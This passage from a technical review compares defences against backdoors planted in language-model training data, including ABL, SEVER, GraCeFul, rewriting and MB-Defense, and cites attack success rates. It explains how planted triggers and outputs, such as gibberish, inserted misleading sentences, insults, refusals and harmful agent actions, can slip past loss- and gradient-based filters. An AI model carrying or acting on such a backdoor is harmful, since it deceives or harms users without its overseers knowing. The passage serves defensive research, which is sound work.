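Loss is also harder to interpret for text than for image labels. A document's loss is an average over its tokens, and most of it depends on how predictable the writing is. Suppose a planted document has 1,000 tokens, 20 of them the attacker's chosen output. If learning the backdoor lowers the loss on those 20 tokens from 6 to 0.1, the document's average loss falls by only about 0.12. Two genuine documents can easily differ by more than that. For example, a standard software licence that appears on thousands of websites will have a much lower loss than a poem.

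With the gibberish backdoor, the loss can stay high even after the model has learned the rule perfectly. If the output is random tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000, the model's best prediction is to give each token an equal probability, which leaves a loss of ln 200,000 ≈ 12.2 per token. ABL would never isolate these documents, however quickly the model learned the backdoor. A filter for high losses might catch them, along with damaged files and long lists of serial numbers. If the attacker's output were fluent prose, the planted documents could have an ordinary loss.

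ABL also assumes that all the planted examples have the same target class. Text has no classes in this sense. An attacker can choose one fixed sentence as the target output, which is close to a single class, or a change of language or attitude, which produces different words in every document. Gradient ascent on a whole document then lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the many ordinary ones.

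SEVER is hard to use on large language models partly because the gradients take up so much space. A single gradient for a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing one for each of 155 million documents would take about 4 million terabytes. A defender could compress the gradients or use only one layer, but the planted documents would still be a tiny fraction of the data. The spectral-signatures proof requires a gap between planted and genuine features of 24σ when 1% of the data is planted, and about 1,900σ when 0.00016% is. Smaller gaps may be detectable in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

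### What returns in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning avoids some of these obstacles. Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, has 52,000 examples, about as many as CIFAR-10 has training images. Developers commonly train on such data for several epochs, and Hu and colleagues used five in their first round of fine-tuning.

| What the defence needs | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Several passes over the same examples | Often missing | Usually available |
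| Affordable retraining | No | Often |
| Per-example gradients | Impractical for the whole model | Practical for one layer |
| A short output shared by all planted examples | Depends on the attack | Depends on the attack |
| A loss that separates planted from genuine examples | Doubtful | Uncertain |

The weights in ABL's unlearning loss also look better here, though isolating the right examples is still the difficult part. If an attacker planted 1,000 of the 52,000 Alpaca examples and ABL isolated 520 examples, all of them planted, the isolated set would have about 107 times the weight of the remaining 480 planted examples. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the ratio was only 11.

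Overall training loss is of little use for telling whether a model has a backdoor. In one set of four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues that differed only in random seed, the final losses were within 0.007 of one another, but the attack success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. They compared the losses of whole runs, so ranking individual examples by loss might still have picked out the poisoned ones.

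A defence applied during fine-tuning can't isolate documents that an attacker planted in the pretraining data, and further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove their effect. In Hu and colleagues' most successful attack, the largest model took the harmful action on 92.0% of prompts after the first round of clean fine-tuning and on 92.7% at the end of training. Souly and colleagues, however, found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor.

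### Earlier relatives of ABL for language models

In *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tried to stop training before the model learned the trigger. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews, news articles and hateful posts. They observed that the model learned the main task first and the trigger later. This order is the opposite of what ABL assumes and closer to the reason ITLM stops early.

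They used three ways to keep the model in the first stage: fewer epochs, a lower learning rate, and less capacity to change. They limited capacity by freezing the original model and generating all the adjustable parameters from a small network with a narrow middle layer. In a test on film reviews with meaningless inserted words as the trigger, reducing that layer from 32 numbers to 4 cut the ASR from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.7%.

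Early stopping and a lower learning rate were much less effective against a trigger made by rewriting news articles into a particular sentence structure. Zhu, Qin and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changed the articles so much that the model learned the trigger easily. In text, as in images, the order of learning seems to depend on the trigger.

*Setting the Trap* (2023) applies backdoor trapping to pretrained language models, using a "honeypot" to capture the backdoor. It cites both ABL and *Trap and Replace*.

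### Gradients in a generative model

None of the language-model studies discussed here runs ITLM, SEVER or ABL itself on a model that generates text. Besides GradSentry, the method most like SEVER is GraCeFul, which Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. It works in four steps:

1. Compute each example's gradient for the model's output layer, before any fine-tuning.
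2. Apply a cosine transform, which separates slow variation across the gradient matrix from fast variation, and keep the 1/64 of the result that describes the slowest.
3. Compress this to 32 numbers per example and sort the examples into two clusters.
4. Delete the smaller cluster and fine-tune on the rest.

GraCeFul may work partly because of when it measures gradients. SEVER measures them after training, when those of a learned backdoor are close to zero, whereas GraCeFul measures them while the model's loss on the attacker's output is still high. The choice of layer also matters, since using the first attention layer instead of the output layer left the attack success rate between 60% and 99%.

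The main tests used Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were planted. Three attacks made the model add a misleading sentence to its answers. GraCeFul reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 12 tests, with little change in clean accuracy. On one dataset it missed 11% to 13% of the planted examples, but too few remained to create a working backdoor. For one attack, filtering took 40 minutes, and the whole process took about 9% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Storing the gradients requires a lot of memory.

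CUBE, an older method that clusters the model's internal features, also reduced the attack success rate to zero but deleted far more genuine data. In one test on the FreebaseQA dataset, where 10% of the examples were planted, its reported scores imply that it removed about three genuine examples for every planted one, or roughly 40% of the dataset in total.

GraCeFul's results are strong against attacks that add the same sentence to every planted answer, but more varied outputs might not form such a compact cluster. GraCeFul also always deletes the smaller of two clusters, so it would remove genuine examples from a clean dataset. Those could be the only examples of an unusual subject, in which case the model would lose its only training on it.

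### Rewriting the data

A defender can rewrite all the training examples instead of choosing which to delete. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) give a second language model each fine-tuning example, along with similar examples from a collection of harmless text, and ask it for a safe version. The rewriting may remove the trigger, the harmful answer or both. Rare genuine examples stay in the dataset in some form, though rewriting could remove what made them useful.

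Halloran and Bhatt tested the method on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This table gives the average ASR over five backdoor attacks:

| Defence | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6 |
| CROW, which changes the training procedure | 68.6 |
| CleanGen, which changes how the trained model generates text | 49.0 |
| Rewriting without the harmless examples | 40.2 |
| Rewriting with the harmless examples | 30.7 |

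Rewriting did better than the alternatives on average, but nearly a third of triggered requests still succeeded, with rates ranging from 16.5% to 44.6% across models. Halloran and Bhatt prove that supplying harmless examples makes a safe rewrite more likely, but not how much more likely. In one test, their method increased the total running time by 38.5%, from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen increased it by 619%.

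Rewriting also works against poisoned examples that share no trigger, which ABL has no obvious way to deal with. When harmful examples were used to weaken a model's refusals in general, rewriting reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 55%.

### Planting a backdoor on purpose

MB-Defense avoids the problem of isolation by planting its own examples. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, add four of their own triggers to the fine-tuning data, each in 1% of the examples and paired with a string of unrelated words. The model learns these backdoors along with the attacker's. The defender then trains it on 128 checked examples to answer normally when the defender's triggers are present. Kim and Lee expect this to disable the attacker's trigger too, because the model will have learned to treat all the triggers similarly.

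They checked this by measuring how each trigger changes the model's internal features. On average, about 25% to 37% of the change caused by one side's trigger lay in the two main directions of change caused by the other side's, compared with at most about 0.1% for random directions.

The second stage rewards the model for preferring the normal answer y to the planted one y_d when a defensive trigger is present in the request x_d. The reward is

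log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer and σ is a function that approaches 1 as its input grows. Once the normal answer is much more likely, the reward barely changes and the push fades. ABL's gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

The tests used Alpaca with 20% of the examples planted by the attacker. The figures are averages over four triggers and two behaviours, insulting the user and refusing to answer. Each cell in the last two columns gives the ASR, then clean accuracy.

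| Model | Clean accuracy after clean training | No defence | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.8 | 88.5 / 45.4 | 1.4 / 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.4 | 66.4 / 77.7 | 0.5 / 79.8 |

MB-Defense nearly eliminated the backdoors, but clean accuracy on Qwen3-8B remained more than ten points below that of a model trained on clean data. The defense also depends on the number of defensive triggers. In a test on a smaller model, two or four triggers kept the ASR below 2% against all four attacks. With one trigger, one attack had an ASR of 99%, and with six, the ASR ranged from 39% to 97%. Kim and Lee think too many triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. A defender would need to choose the number of triggers without knowing the attack.

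These results aren't directly comparable with those for rewriting, because the attacks, models and measures of success differ. MB-Defense had a much lower ASR, but planted examples made up a large share of the data in its tests. Those tests don't show how well it would work against an attacker who planted 1,000 examples among 52,000.

### Poisoning that filters don't catch

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that some poisoning of fine-tuning data survives data-level defences, including spectral signatures and paraphrasing every answer. Methods that only remove examples work only if the planted examples differ measurably from genuine ones. If they don't, a stricter threshold just discards more genuine data. Rewording every example may also leave the harmful influence in place.

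The 11 defences in that study didn't include ITLM, SEVER or ABL, which use losses or gradients from training. They might catch what the tested filters missed, but nobody has shown this. The attack's effect also depended on the share of training examples that were planted, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, so a defender can't assume that every attack relies on a small, distinct group of examples. Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers also audit the trained model and examine its internal workings. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before it runs, which can stop a harmful action even if the defender never finds the text that caused it.
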